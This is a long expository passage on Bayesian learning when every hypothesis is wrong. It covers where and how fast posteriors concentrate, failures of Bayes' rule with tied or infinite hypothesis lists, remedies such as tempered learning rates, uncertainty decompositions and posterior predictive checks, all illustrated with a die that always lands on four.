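"Consistency" normally means that an estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate. Shalizi explains in a review of White's later monograph that for misspecified models it has to mean something weaker, convergence to the best approximation to the truth.

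Some hypothesis spaces, such as the space of all smooth curves, are too large to describe with a fixed number of parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior also concentrates near the best available hypothesis in such spaces, under two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses nearly as good as the best one, and the space must not be too complex. They measure complexity by the number of suitable convex sets needed to cover the hypotheses at a given distance from the best one. (A set of distributions is convex if it contains every average of its members.) The two conditions also determine how quickly the posterior concentrates. The theorem assumes that the smallest divergence is finite, which excludes the strict die.

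Giving some prior probability to nearly optimal hypotheses is not enough to guarantee that an agent converges to the best one. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give two counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. When the truth is in the hypothesis space, a hypothesis with a divergence near 0 must closely resemble it, but when the truth is outside, a hypothesis can have almost the smallest possible divergence and still look very different from the best one.

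In their first counterexample, the prior gives positive probability to nearly optimal hypotheses, however strictly one defines "nearly", but none to hypotheses that resemble the best one. The posterior then can't concentrate near the best one, because the prior puts no probability there. In their second counterexample, the prior also gives positive probability to hypotheses that resemble the best one, but the posterior can still fail to concentrate near it.

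Ramamoorthi and colleagues also prove a positive result, more simply than Kleijn and van der Vaart do. If the prior meets the condition about nearly optimal hypotheses, the posterior probability goes to 0 for any convex set of distributions whose divergences all exceed the smallest one by at least some fixed margin. A single hypothesis is a convex set, since the only average of its members is itself. For a finite list with one best member, the result therefore rules out each rival in turn, as the proof with the law of large numbers did. The difficulties arise when there are too many rivals to rule out one at a time.

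### How quickly the agent becomes sure

Berk's theorem describes where the posterior concentrates in the limit, but not how fast. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it concentrates exponentially fast when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as it is for a die. Their main theorem concerns the hypotheses whose divergence is within ε of the smallest. After t observations, the posterior odds in favour of these hypotheses over all the others are at least a constant times exp(αεt), where α can be any number below 1.

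Fudenberg and colleagues measure the divergence from the frequencies observed so far rather than from the true distribution, so their theorem holds for every sequence of data on which Bayes' rule is defined, even if the observations are not independent or the process changes over time. An earlier theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave a similar guarantee, but only for priors that cover every possible distribution over the outcomes, so it couldn't apply to a misspecified agent. The newer theorem requires only that the prior give enough weight to the neighborhood of each hypothesis it doesn't exclude. Any finite list of hypotheses with positive priors meets this condition.

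The unequal softened die shows how tight the bound is. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so the 1-bit advantage of "six" becomes ln 2, or about 0.69. For any ε below 0.69, only "six" is within ε of the smallest divergence. The theorem therefore guarantees that the odds eventually grow by at least any chosen factor below 2 per roll, and in fact they exactly double with each roll.

Fudenberg and colleagues also show how fast the convergence in Berk's theorem happens when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The posterior probability away from the best hypotheses shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate, except with a probability that also shrinks exponentially.

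As with the detective's coin, only the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to a four affects how quickly the agent becomes sure of one, so quick certainty doesn't show that the hypotheses are good. Two hypotheses that assigned a four probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79 would both forecast well, with a divergence of about a third of a bit, but the agent would need about 550 fours to become 99.9% sure of the better one. With the far worse hypotheses of the unequal softened version, it needs only ten.

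### Closest in KL divergence

The best available hypothesis is the closest to the truth only in the sense of KL divergence, which ignores the distances between faces and doesn't change when the faces are relabelled. "Six" therefore gains no advantage from being two steps from four on the number line when "one" is three steps away. This is why the less confident hypothesis wins in the unequal softened version, even if it is "one".

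The distance between faces would matter to someone predicting how far a piece will move along a board when it advances by the number rolled. In the unequal softened version, the agent's forecast has a mean of 3.43 before the first roll, only 0.57 below the true value of 4. This is partly luck, because the errors of the two hypotheses nearly cancel. As the agent becomes sure of "six", the mean rises to 5.70 and the error triples. If "one" is the less confident hypothesis instead, the agent becomes sure of "one" and the mean falls from 3.58 to 1.30. In both cases, the agent's log loss improves while its estimate of the distance gets worse.

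A modeller who cares about distance can build it into the hypotheses. Suppose "near six" gives six the highest probability and halves it with each step away, while "near one" does the same starting from one. Four then has a probability of 8/63 under "near six" and 4/63 under "near one". Each four again doubles the odds in favour of "near six", this time because four is closer to six than to one. The floor falls to 2.98 bits, which is still worse than treating the die as fair.

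Fudenberg and colleagues point out that their rate bounds how often an agent will choose an action that isn't optimal under the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. For the die, the optimal action under "six" is to bet on six, which loses every time. This bound is useful only if actions that work well under the best available hypothesis also work well for the real die.

The Stanford notes show that when an analyst fits an exponential distribution to waiting times, the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is 1 divided by the average wait. With enough data, the fitted distribution therefore has the right mean, whatever shape the real one has. If a bus always takes between nine and eleven minutes to arrive, with an average of ten, the analyst will estimate the average correctly but give a 39% chance to a wait of less than five minutes. The fit is useful for calculating how many hours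 a year passengers spend waiting, but misleading for someone deciding whether there is time to buy a coffee.

Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a more important case, in which a researcher estimates a curve from noisy measurements and assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. Under suitable conditions, the posterior still converges to the true curve when the noise isn't normal. Every hypothesis is then false as a complete description of the data, but the best one has the right curve. White concludes more generally that the limit of the estimate may or may not be correct for a particular quantity of interest. That depends on the quantity and on how the model is wrong, and can't be determined from the convergence theorem alone.

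### The width of the posterior

People usually read the width of a posterior as a measure of how uncertain an estimate is. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies this reading when the model is correct, is smooth and has a fixed number of parameters. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and its spread matches the sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary across repetitions of the experiment. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, then also works as a 95% confidence interval, so it would contain the true parameter in about 95% of repetitions.

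Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that this match generally fails when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on a good estimate of the best available parameter value, but its width can be wrong by any factor.

For a model with one parameter, two quantities determine the widths. Let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from the best value. Let S be the average squared slope of the log-likelihood at that value, which measures how much single observations pull the estimate one way or the other. After n observations:

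posterior variance ≈ 1/(nV)

sampling variance ≈ S/(nV²)

S equals V and the two variances agree if the model is correct, but S and V usually differ if it is wrong. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich formula because, with several parameters, the matrix for S is between two copies of the inverse of V.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes measurements have an unknown mean and a variance of 1, while their true variance is σ². The posterior converges to the true mean, but V = 1 and S = σ², so a 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on each side, while the correct interval would extend 1.96σ/√n. If the true standard deviation is 3, the credible interval contains the true mean in only 49% of repetitions, and if it is 10, in only 16%. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the mean more than 99.9% of the time and is twice as wide as necessary.

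More data doesn't correct these percentages, because both intervals shrink at the same rate. The posterior's width depends on how much noise the hypotheses assume, and in this model they all assume the same wrong amount.

For the waiting times, the model exaggerates the uncertainty. The exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so an analyst who trusts it expects waits to vary by about ten minutes. If the waits are spread evenly between nine and eleven minutes, their standard deviation is 0.58 minutes, and the usual standard error is about 17 times too large. The Stanford notes recommend estimating S and V separately from the data, which for this model means replacing the assumed spread of the waits with the observed one. White similarly concluded that standard hypothesis tests are invalid under misspecification, and he proposed more general versions that remain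 valid.

The die always lands on four, so there is no sampling error. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the unequal softened hypotheses will get the same posterior, 97% for "six" after five fours. The remaining 3% therefore doesn't measure how much the result would vary. The sandwich formula wouldn't help the agent find the truth either. It corrects the uncertainty about which hypothesis is the best available, and after 100 fours the agent is already almost certain, correctly, that "six" is the best.

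## When the agent fails to find the best available hypothesis

The simplest form of the theorem about where the posterior concentrates assumes a finite list of hypotheses with a single best one. If two hypotheses tie for best, or the list is infinite, an agent that follows Bayes' rule may never settle on the best available hypothesis. It can also forecast worse than a fixed average of its hypotheses.

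### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, gives a simple example of a tie. An agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 and that it lands heads with probability 0.8. Both have a KL divergence of 0.32 bits from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so from an even prior:

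log₂(odds of 0.8 to 0.2) = 2 × (heads − tails)

In the equal softened version of the die, the two hypotheses also tied, but the odds never moved because both gave every four the same probability. The coin's two hypotheses give each toss different probabilities, and their errors cancel only on average. The gap between heads and tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability on each toss. Its typical size after n tosses is √n, or 10 after 100 tosses. A gap of 10 makes the log odds 20 bits and the odds about a million to one. The gap is at least that large in 37% of runs, so the agent often becomes almost certain of a hypothesis that is false and no better than the other.

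| Tosses | Typical gap | Odds at that gap | Average number of ties so far | Average loss above the entropy (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 10⁶ to 1 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 79 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁶⁰² to 1 | 797 | 0.32 |

The random walk always returns to zero eventually, where the two hypotheses are tied, and about half of these ties lead to a change of favourite. The agent therefore keeps switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, at longer and longer intervals.

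An agent that never updated its even prior would always give heads its true probability of 1/2. The agent that updates loses about 0.32 bits more per toss in the long run, because it spends most of its time nearly certain of one hypothesis. This extra loss is slightly smaller at first, when ties are more frequent and the agent's forecast is more often close to 1/2.

Biologists may face the same problem when they use Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees. These methods often give one tree a posterior close to 1 when the evidence doesn't justify it. According to van Ommen, Yang conjectured in 2007 that the cause is a more complicated version of the coin problem, which he called the "fair balance paradox".

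If the coin is slightly biased, the tie disappears but learning is still slow. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The hypothesis that this probability is 0.8 is now the better one, and the agent's posterior converges to it. But after 50 tosses, there is still about a 10% chance that the agent doesn't favour it. If the hypothesis were true, that chance would be below one in 10,000.

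### Why the agent misses the best mixture

With the 0.6 coin, even an agent that has found the best hypothesis loses 0.15 bits per toss more than necessary. Giving 2/3 of the weight to the hypothesis 0.8 and 1/3 to 0.2 would produce a forecast of exactly 0.6. The agent could make this forecast, because it also averages the hypotheses by weight, but over many tosses Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to 0.8.

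This happens because each hypothesis describes the whole sequence of tosses. A posterior of 1/2 means that the agent is unsure which hypothesis produced all the tosses, not that it thinks each produced half of them. For example, if ten tosses of the fair coin give five heads and five tails, both hypotheses assign that sequence a probability of 0.16⁵, or about 0.0001, and so does the agent's average of the two. A forecaster that mixed the hypotheses evenly on every toss would assign it a probability of 0.5¹⁰, about nine times as high. The agent has no hypothesis that mixes them this way, so updating can't favor the better forecast.

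The same can happen with a die. Suppose the agent with the equally weighted softened hypotheses "one" and "six" watches a die that lands only on one and six, each half the time. An even mixture of the two hypotheses would have a divergence of only 0.06 bits per roll, but each hypothesis alone has a divergence of 2.36 bits. Each roll changes the odds between them by a factor of 95, so the agent soon becomes almost certain of one hypothesis or the other.

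### Learners that settle on the best mixture

An agent can reach the best mixture if it deliberately underreacts to the data. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

The weight γ shrinks with each observation, for example as 1/n after n observations. It must shrink fast enough for the effect of chance to disappear, but slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. For a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations, Bervoets and colleagues prove that the agent's forecast then converges to the mixture of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If some mixture equals the truth, the forecast converges to the truth.

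The fair coin shows why this works. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis 0.8 a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule raises this to 0.973 after a head and lowers it to 0.692 after a tail. The two changes are equally large in log odds, but the resulting probabilities average 0.833, which is below 0.9. On average, the update therefore moves the belief towards 1/2, where the forecast is right. If the agent moves all the way to the posterior after each toss, the random changes are too large for this tendency to matter. If it takes many small steps instead, the random changes largely cancel and the tendency remains. With a small constant γ, the belief never settles but spends most of its time near the best mixture.

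Bervoets and colleagues apply their result to an agent that is wrong about causes. In their example, diet affects sleep and both affect health, but the agent assumes that diet and sleep are independent. None of the agent's hypotheses can describe the correlation between diet and sleep, but a mixture of them can, so the cautious learner ends up with correct forecasts and the Bayesian doesn't.

Better forecasts don't always mean better beliefs about the question of interest. We can recast an example from Bervoets and colleagues as a medical test repeated many times on a patient who is ill. The test is positive 2/3 of the time, but the agent thinks it is positive 9/10 of the time for ill patients and 1/10 of the time for healthy ones. A Bayesian correctly becomes certain that the patient is ill. The cautious learner correctly forecasts a positive result with probability 2/3, but its probability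 of illness stays at 17/24, or about 71%.

The rule can't help the agent whose die always lands on four. Mixing helps the agent with the coin because the truth lies between its two hypotheses, but no mixture of "one" and "six" gives four a high probability. In the unequal softened version, the best mixture is "six" alone, so the cautious learner reaches the same conclusion as Bayes' rule, only more slowly. The theorem doesn't cover the strict version, because it requires each hypothesis to give positive probability to every outcome that occurs.

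### A posterior that never reaches the best hypothesis

With an infinite list, the agent can fail even if one hypothesis is clearly the best. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this for an agent that sorts cases into two classes, as a spam filter does. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that chooses the hypothesis giving the shortest encoding of the data, and it fails in the same way.)

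In their construction, each case has a yes-or-no label and an endless list of yes-or-no features. Each of the agent's classifiers predicts the label by copying one feature. Suppose that classifier 0 is wrong at random 20% of the time. The others are always right on the 40% of cases that are easy and no better than a coin toss on the 60% that are hard, so each is wrong 30% of the time overall. To use Bayes' rule, the agent turns each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that its error rate is the same for every case. All of these hypotheses are false, because the features together reveal which cases are easy and what their labels are.

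After 1,000 cases, about 600 have been hard. The probability that a given inferior classifier got all of them right by luck is about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, but the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ probably did. The prior falls only slightly faster than 1/k for the kth classifier, so the lucky classifier's prior penalty is only a little over 600 bits. Classifier 0 has made about 200 errors, and its log loss on the labels is about 722 bits. The lucky classifier has made no errors, so its posterior is far higher despite its low prior.

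The lucky classifier is right about only half of new hard cases, so it soon loses its lead. By then, another classifier further down the list has been right about every case so far. As the data accumulate, the probability that the posterior favours an inferior classifier approaches 1. When the agent predicts with the whole posterior, its error rate also stays close to or above that of the inferior classifiers. In this construction, the agent's error rate can be almost 36% when the best classifier's is 20%.

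The agent will fail whatever prior below 1 it gives the best hypothesis. If that hypothesis were true, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would guarantee that the agent learned it.

The agent's total log loss stays low throughout. As with the die, it exceeds the best hypothesis's total by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. Grünwald and Langford use this to limit how badly the agent can classify. Whenever the agent chooses the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that case is at least one bit. Its error rate therefore can't exceed the best hypothesis's average log loss by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. If the best classifier has an error rate of 1%, for example, the agent's long-run error rate is at most about 8%.

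The data do contain enough information to find the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that another method succeeds, which chooses the classifier with the smallest sum of its observed error rate and this penalty, where m is the number of cases:

√((ln(1/prior) + ln m) / 2m)

After 1,000 cases, the lucky classifier has an observed error rate of 0 but a penalty of about 0.46. Classifier 0, with a prior of 1/2, has an error rate of about 0.20 and a penalty of 0.06. Its total is lower, so the agent chooses it.

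### Fitting a curve

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a similar failure in a more ordinary task, fitting a curve to points. They showed it with simulations, not a proof. For each point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they chose x at random between −1 and 1 and drew y from a normal distribution centered at 0. On tails, they set both x and y to 0.

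The agent's hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, with normally distributed noise of the same size at every x. The best available hypothesis was the flat line y = 0, which was the true curve and had a substantial prior. The hypotheses were wrong only about the noise, because half the points had none.

With 100 points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the agent's average curve swung well away from the true curve, which is a flat line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), the same method worked very well. Those points caused the failure, even though they have no noise and lie exactly on the true curve, so they ought to make it easier to find.

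The main experiments used separate random inputs instead of powers of x, and the results were similar. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex hypotheses. Van Ommen reports that, with up to 50 inputs, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until the sample reached about 100 points. The posterior then began to settle near the best hypothesis. In another experiment, the agent used a single complex model instead of choosing among many. It also recovered, but it needed a far larger sample than it would have if the model had been correct.

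The agent's log loss was again excellent. After about 90 points, its total was more than 40 bits lower than that of the best single hypothesis. Van Ommen explains that many curves that disagree elsewhere can combine into a very confident, correct forecast at x = 0, where half the points are. This lowers the log loss by more than bad forecasts at other values of x raise it, so the average beats the best hypothesis even though the curves in it are poor. Someone would have reason to change the method only if they wanted the curve itself, not just low log loss.

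### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior of h ∝ prior of h × (probability of the data under h)^η

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and at a rate of 0 the agent never learns. Rates in between give the prior more influence than Bayes' rule does, so the agent needs more evidence to favor a complex curve over a simple one.

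The right rate depends on the unknown truth, so the paper proposes a method called SafeBayes to choose it from the data. For each candidate rate, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and forecasts each point from the ones before it. It scores each hypothesis separately and averages the losses, weighted by the posterior, instead of scoring the averaged forecast. Poor hypotheses then can't get a good score by averaging to a good forecast. SafeBayes chooses the rate with the smallest total loss, and in most runs of the main experiment that rate was about 0.4. SafeBayes's forecasts had much lower squared error than those of standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and were hardly worse when it was right.

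A lower learning rate shrinks each step in log odds, whereas the cautious updating that Bervoets and colleagues study shrinks each step in probability. They show that if one hypothesis is best, an agent with a lower learning rate still becomes certain of that hypothesis instead of reaching the best mixture. With the fair coin, a rate of 0.5 halves each step from two bits to one. After 100 tosses, a typical gap between heads and tails gives odds of about 1,000 to one instead of a million to one, but the log odds still follow a random walk.

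For the die, the learning rate changes only how fast the agent moves between "one" and "six". In the unequal softened version with a rate of 0.4, each four multiplies the odds of "six" by 1.32 instead of 2, so the agent needs about 25 fours instead of ten to become 99.9% sure of "six". The error floor stays the same because it doesn't depend on how the agent sets its weights. In the strict version, a probability of 0 raised to a positive power is still 0, so the posterior is still undefined.

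### Forecasting only with members of the space

Since averaging can hide poor hypotheses, an agent might instead choose one hypothesis before each observation and use its forecast alone. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Duchi, Marsden and Valiant, 2021) shows how much regret this can cause, where regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight.

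An agent that must forecast the fair coin's chance of heads as either 0.2 or 0.8 loses an average of 1.32 bits per toss whichever it picks. The best hypothesis in hindsight loses less than that in total, and the saving in bits equals the final difference between the numbers of heads and tails. The agent's average regret is therefore about 8 bits after 100 tosses and 80 after 10,000. If an agent instead averages the two hypotheses by Bayes' rule, its regret never exceeds one bit.

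Duchi and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression and several similar models, an agent restricted to predicting with single hypotheses can have regret that grows at least in proportion to √(γn), where n is the number of observations and γ is how far, in total variation distance, the truth may be from the nearest hypothesis. An agent that averages over hypotheses can keep its regret to about d log n, where d is the number of parameters. When n goes from 100 to 10,000, √(γn) grows tenfold and d log n only doubles. The restriction matters less for ordinary linear regression. For logistic regression, the √(γn) bound holds only up to a certain sample size, but that size grows exponentially with the allowed range of the data and parameters.

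They also tested averaging on images of the digits 3 and 8. The model used features learned from handwritten digits, and they made it misspecified by mixing in typed digits. They compared one fitted model with a weighted average of ten, each fitted to a random two-thirds of the data. As the share of typed digits rose from 0 to 20%, the single model got worse, while the weighted average performed about as well as before.

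An agent with low regret can still miss the best mixture of hypotheses, because regret measures its performance only against single hypotheses. Duchi and colleagues give an example in which a mixture of two hypotheses predicts perfectly but the best single hypothesis has no predictive power. They also prove that, in well-behaved cases, the agent's averaged forecast becomes almost identical to a single hypothesis's forecast.

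### Whether these failures happen in practice

These examples are arguably contrived. Few people would consider only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 for a coin, and anyone who plotted Grünwald and van Ommen's data would notice that half the points are in the same place. Van Ommen concedes that a person who looked at the data would probably have chosen a better model. Grünwald and van Ommen present their example mainly as proof that such failures can happen in principle, and say that further study is needed to learn whether similar ones occur with real data.

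Grünwald and Langford answer the related objection that Bayesian inference wasn't designed for false models by replying that people use it with them all the time, especially for classification, because they often don't know how the errors arise. But they admit that the standard way of turning classifiers into probabilistic hypotheses is mostly used for classifiers that output a number, such as neural networks, while theirs output only yes or no. They suspect that similar failures are possible for classifiers that output a number but haven't proved it.

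The proof and the simulations show that Bayes' rule can miss a good hypothesis on the agent's list, but not how often this happens. The typed digits come closer to real data, but they show only that averaging beats a single fitted model, not that Bayes' rule fails. Van Ommen argues for taking precautions because a harmful kind of misspecification may be much harder to spot in real data than in his example.

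He calls misspecification "bad" if the agent's averaged forecast can stay far from every single hypothesis, and "benign" if no mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one. The unequal softened die is benign, since no mixture beats "six". Benign here means only that Bayes' rule finds the best available hypothesis, which may still forecast badly.

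## How an agent can tell that all its hypotheses are wrong

An agent can find the best available hypothesis and still forecast badly, so it needs some way to judge whether the best is good enough. It can't judge this from the posterior, because posterior probabilities always sum to 1 and so can't all fall together, however badly the hypotheses predict. After ten fours, the agent with the unequal softened hypotheses is 99.9% sure of "six", even though "six" gave each four a probability of only 0.02.

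The denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the predictive probability of the data, could serve as a warning. After those ten fours, it has fallen to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. But the rule divides by this number to make the posterior sum to 1, so the number can't be recovered from the posterior alone.

The agent also starts out certain that it will learn the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, trace this to a theorem of Joseph Doob. Under mild conditions, an agent gives prior probability 1 to its posterior concentrating on the true hypothesis. The agent still believes this when the truth is missing from its hypothesis space, because it gives probability 0 to the sequences of data that would keep it from learning the truth, such as endless fours.

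The strict agent gets a clearer warning, because the first time it sees a four, applying Bayes' rule means dividing by 0. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) mentions Pietro Ortoleva's amendment to Bayes' rule, under which an agent that observes an event of probability 0 switches to an alternative. Softening the hypotheses keeps Bayes' rule working but removes this warning.

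### Mistaking error for chance

An agent might try to use its own uncertainty as a warning. The log loss that it expects on the next roll is the entropy of its forecast, which researchers in machine learning often split into two parts:

entropy of the forecast = average entropy of the hypotheses + disagreement among the hypotheses

The first part is the loss that the agent would still expect if it knew which hypothesis was true. Researchers call this "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning that it relates to chance. The second part is the loss that the agent expects to save by learning which hypothesis is true, and they call it "epistemic", meaning that it relates to knowledge. With the unequal softened hypotheses, the two parts change as follows:

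| Fours seen | Expected loss (bits) | Attributed to chance (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Actual loss on the next four (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.387 | 0.552 | 0.835 | 6.06 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.692 | 0.136 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.005 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.000 | 5.64 |

As the agent becomes sure of "six", the disagreement falls to zero. The agent then attributes all its remaining uncertainty to chance, although the die involves no chance. An engineer who relied on disagreement to decide when the agent needed help would see the strongest signal before the first roll and almost none after the tenth.

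With the equal softened hypotheses, the agent makes the opposite mistake. It expects to lose 1.28 bits per roll and attributes 0.88 of them to disagreement between the hypotheses. Fours never change its posterior, so it keeps expecting a 0.88-bit reduction in loss that never happens.

Researchers disagree about whether the error from a poor hypothesis space is aleatoric or epistemic. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, one side counts as aleatoric any uncertainty the best hypothesis in the space would still have after infinite data. Some researchers take it as an axiom that epistemic uncertainty disappears as the sample grows. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that this definition assumes the space can represent the true distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that choosing a richer space can also reduce uncertainty, which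 makes the error epistemic and leaves only what no hypothesis could remove as aleatoric. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen regard the labels as a way for modellers to say which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's usage fits the die better, since an agent that had considered "always four" would have avoided almost all of the loss. But relabelling wouldn't help this agent. It expects to lose 0.70 bits per roll but loses 5.64, so neither part of its calculation includes the extra 4.94 bits.

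The measures can conflict even before any data arrive. In the strict version, "always one" and "always six" disagree completely, so the disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two hypotheses. Another approach measures epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain plausible, which gives a value near zero because there are only two. Neither measure accounts for the missing hypothesis, "always four".

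### Comparing expected and actual loss

The agent can detect the missing 4.94 bits by recording its losses and comparing them with the losses it expected. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) provides a general framework for this comparison. It defines an agent's uncertainty as the loss the agent expects, by its own beliefs, from the action it considers best. For log loss this is the entropy of its forecast, and for squared error it is the variance. The paper distinguishes this uncertainty from the loss the agent actually incurs and from the loss that someone who knew the true distribution would incur. An agent can use its uncertainty to estimate its actual loss, but the estimate may be inaccurate because it comes from the same beliefs that are in question.

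| Forecaster | Data | Expected loss (bits) | Actual average loss (bits) | Loss of someone who knew the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal softened, now sure of "six" | Always four | 0.70 | 5.64 | 0 |
| Unequal softened, now sure of "six" | Four 90% of the time, each other face 2% | 0.70 | 5.53 | 0.70 |
| Equal softened | Always four | 1.28 | 6.64 | 0 |
| Treats the die as fair | Always four | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
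| Learns a coin's bias, assumes independent flips | Strictly alternating heads and tails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the noisier die in the second row, the agent is exactly right about the amount of randomness. Its loss is still almost eight times what it expected, because it is wrong about which face comes up most often.

The test works quickly on the die that always lands on four. An agent that is sure of "six" expects to lose 0.15 bits on nine rolls out of ten and 5.64 bits on the tenth. One large loss is unremarkable, but if "six" is true, three in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and ten in a row 1 in 10 billion. The agent can calculate these losses and probabilities from "six" alone, so it doesn't need to have considered "always four".

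The agent has to compare its loss with the loss it expected, because any particular long sequence is improbable. In the equal softened version, ten fours have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under both hypotheses. A thousand ones have an even lower probability under "one", 5 × 10⁻²³, although they are the most likely sequence of that length. But under "one", the agent expects a loss of about 4 bits over ten rolls, and ten fours give a loss of 66 bits.

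The last two rows of the table show that the test can also miss a fault. A forecaster who treats the die as fair loses 2.58 bits per roll whichever face comes up, so the actual loss equals the expected loss on every possible sequence. The agent that watches the alternating coin also loses as much as it expects to, so detecting either fault requires a different test.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check extends the comparison from log loss to any feature of the data. The statistician George Box advocated such checks in 1980, using forecasts based on the prior. Gelman, Meng and Stern developed a version in 1996 that uses the posterior, and Gelman and Shalizi describe how it works. For ten fours and the unequal softened hypotheses, the steps are:

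1. Calculate the posterior from the real data. Here it gives "six" a probability of 99.9%.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and simulate ten rolls from it.
3. Repeat the second step many times, say 10,000.
4. Choose a test quantity, such as the number of fours, and calculate it for each simulated set and for the real rolls.
5. Find the share of simulated sets in which the quantity is at least as large as in the real data. This share is the predictive p-value.

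About 82% of the simulated sets contain no fours, 17% contain one, and fewer than 2% contain more. The p-value is about 10⁻¹⁷, so in practice none of the 10,000 sets will contain ten fours.

In Box's version, the hypotheses come from the prior. The two versions give almost the same result on this die, but they can disagree. Suppose an agent's prior makes it very unlikely, though not impossible, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the coin then lands heads on 900 of 1,000 flips. The prior fails Box's check on the number of heads, but the posterior can pass because it has moved close to 90% by then.

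The result also depends on the test quantity. In 100 flips of the alternating coin, there are 50 heads, as the fitted model predicts. But there are 99 switches between heads and tails, while the simulated sets average about 49, with a standard deviation of about 5. For the die, counting ones would reveal nothing, because "six" predicts an average of 0.2 ones in ten rolls and the actual number is 0.

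Passing a check is therefore evidence for a model only if the check could have revealed the model's errors. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test "severe" if it had a high probability of revealing an error that was present. The comparison of losses isn't at all severe for the forecaster who treats the die as fair, because that forecaster passes on every sequence. Statisticians also dispute whether checks based on the posterior detect faults often enough, because these checks use the same data to fit and test the model.

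At the other extreme, a large enough sample will expose faults that hardly matter. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the share of heads in a million flips will typically be about 20 standard errors above one half. Yet treating the coin as fair increases the average log loss by only about 0.0003 bits per flip. Gelman and Shalizi assume that every model in social science is false, so they use checks to learn how a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about.

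They usually prefer graphs to p-values. In one project, Gelman and colleagues modelled how income affected voting in the American states, and at first assumed the effect was equally strong in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed this was wrong. When they let the effect vary, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

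### Whether a rejection needs an alternative

Gelman and Shalizi argue that these checks lie outside Bayesian updating and that good statistics needs them. They compare the statistician and the updating agent to an employer and an employee the employer can't fully supervise. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true and changes its beliefs only by Bayes' rule, so the statistician, who chose the hypotheses but doesn't share that certainty, must check its work. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's position "falsificationist Bayesianism" because it combines Bayesian models with Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories.

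Mark Schervish takes the opposing view in a 1995 textbook that Gelman and Shalizi quote. He sees no role for tests that reject a hypothesis without comparing it to another. He argues that if the hypothesis space contains every distribution someone is willing to consider, she can't reject the space without giving up probability models altogether. If she is willing to consider others, she should add them to the space and use Bayes' rule to compare them.

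Gelman and Shalizi seem to be right about the unequal softened die. The agent discovers the fault by comparing its losses with the losses it expected, and it could do so even if it had no idea what to believe instead. Gelman and Shalizi give a similar example from physics, where the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies had shown physicists by the early twentieth century that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

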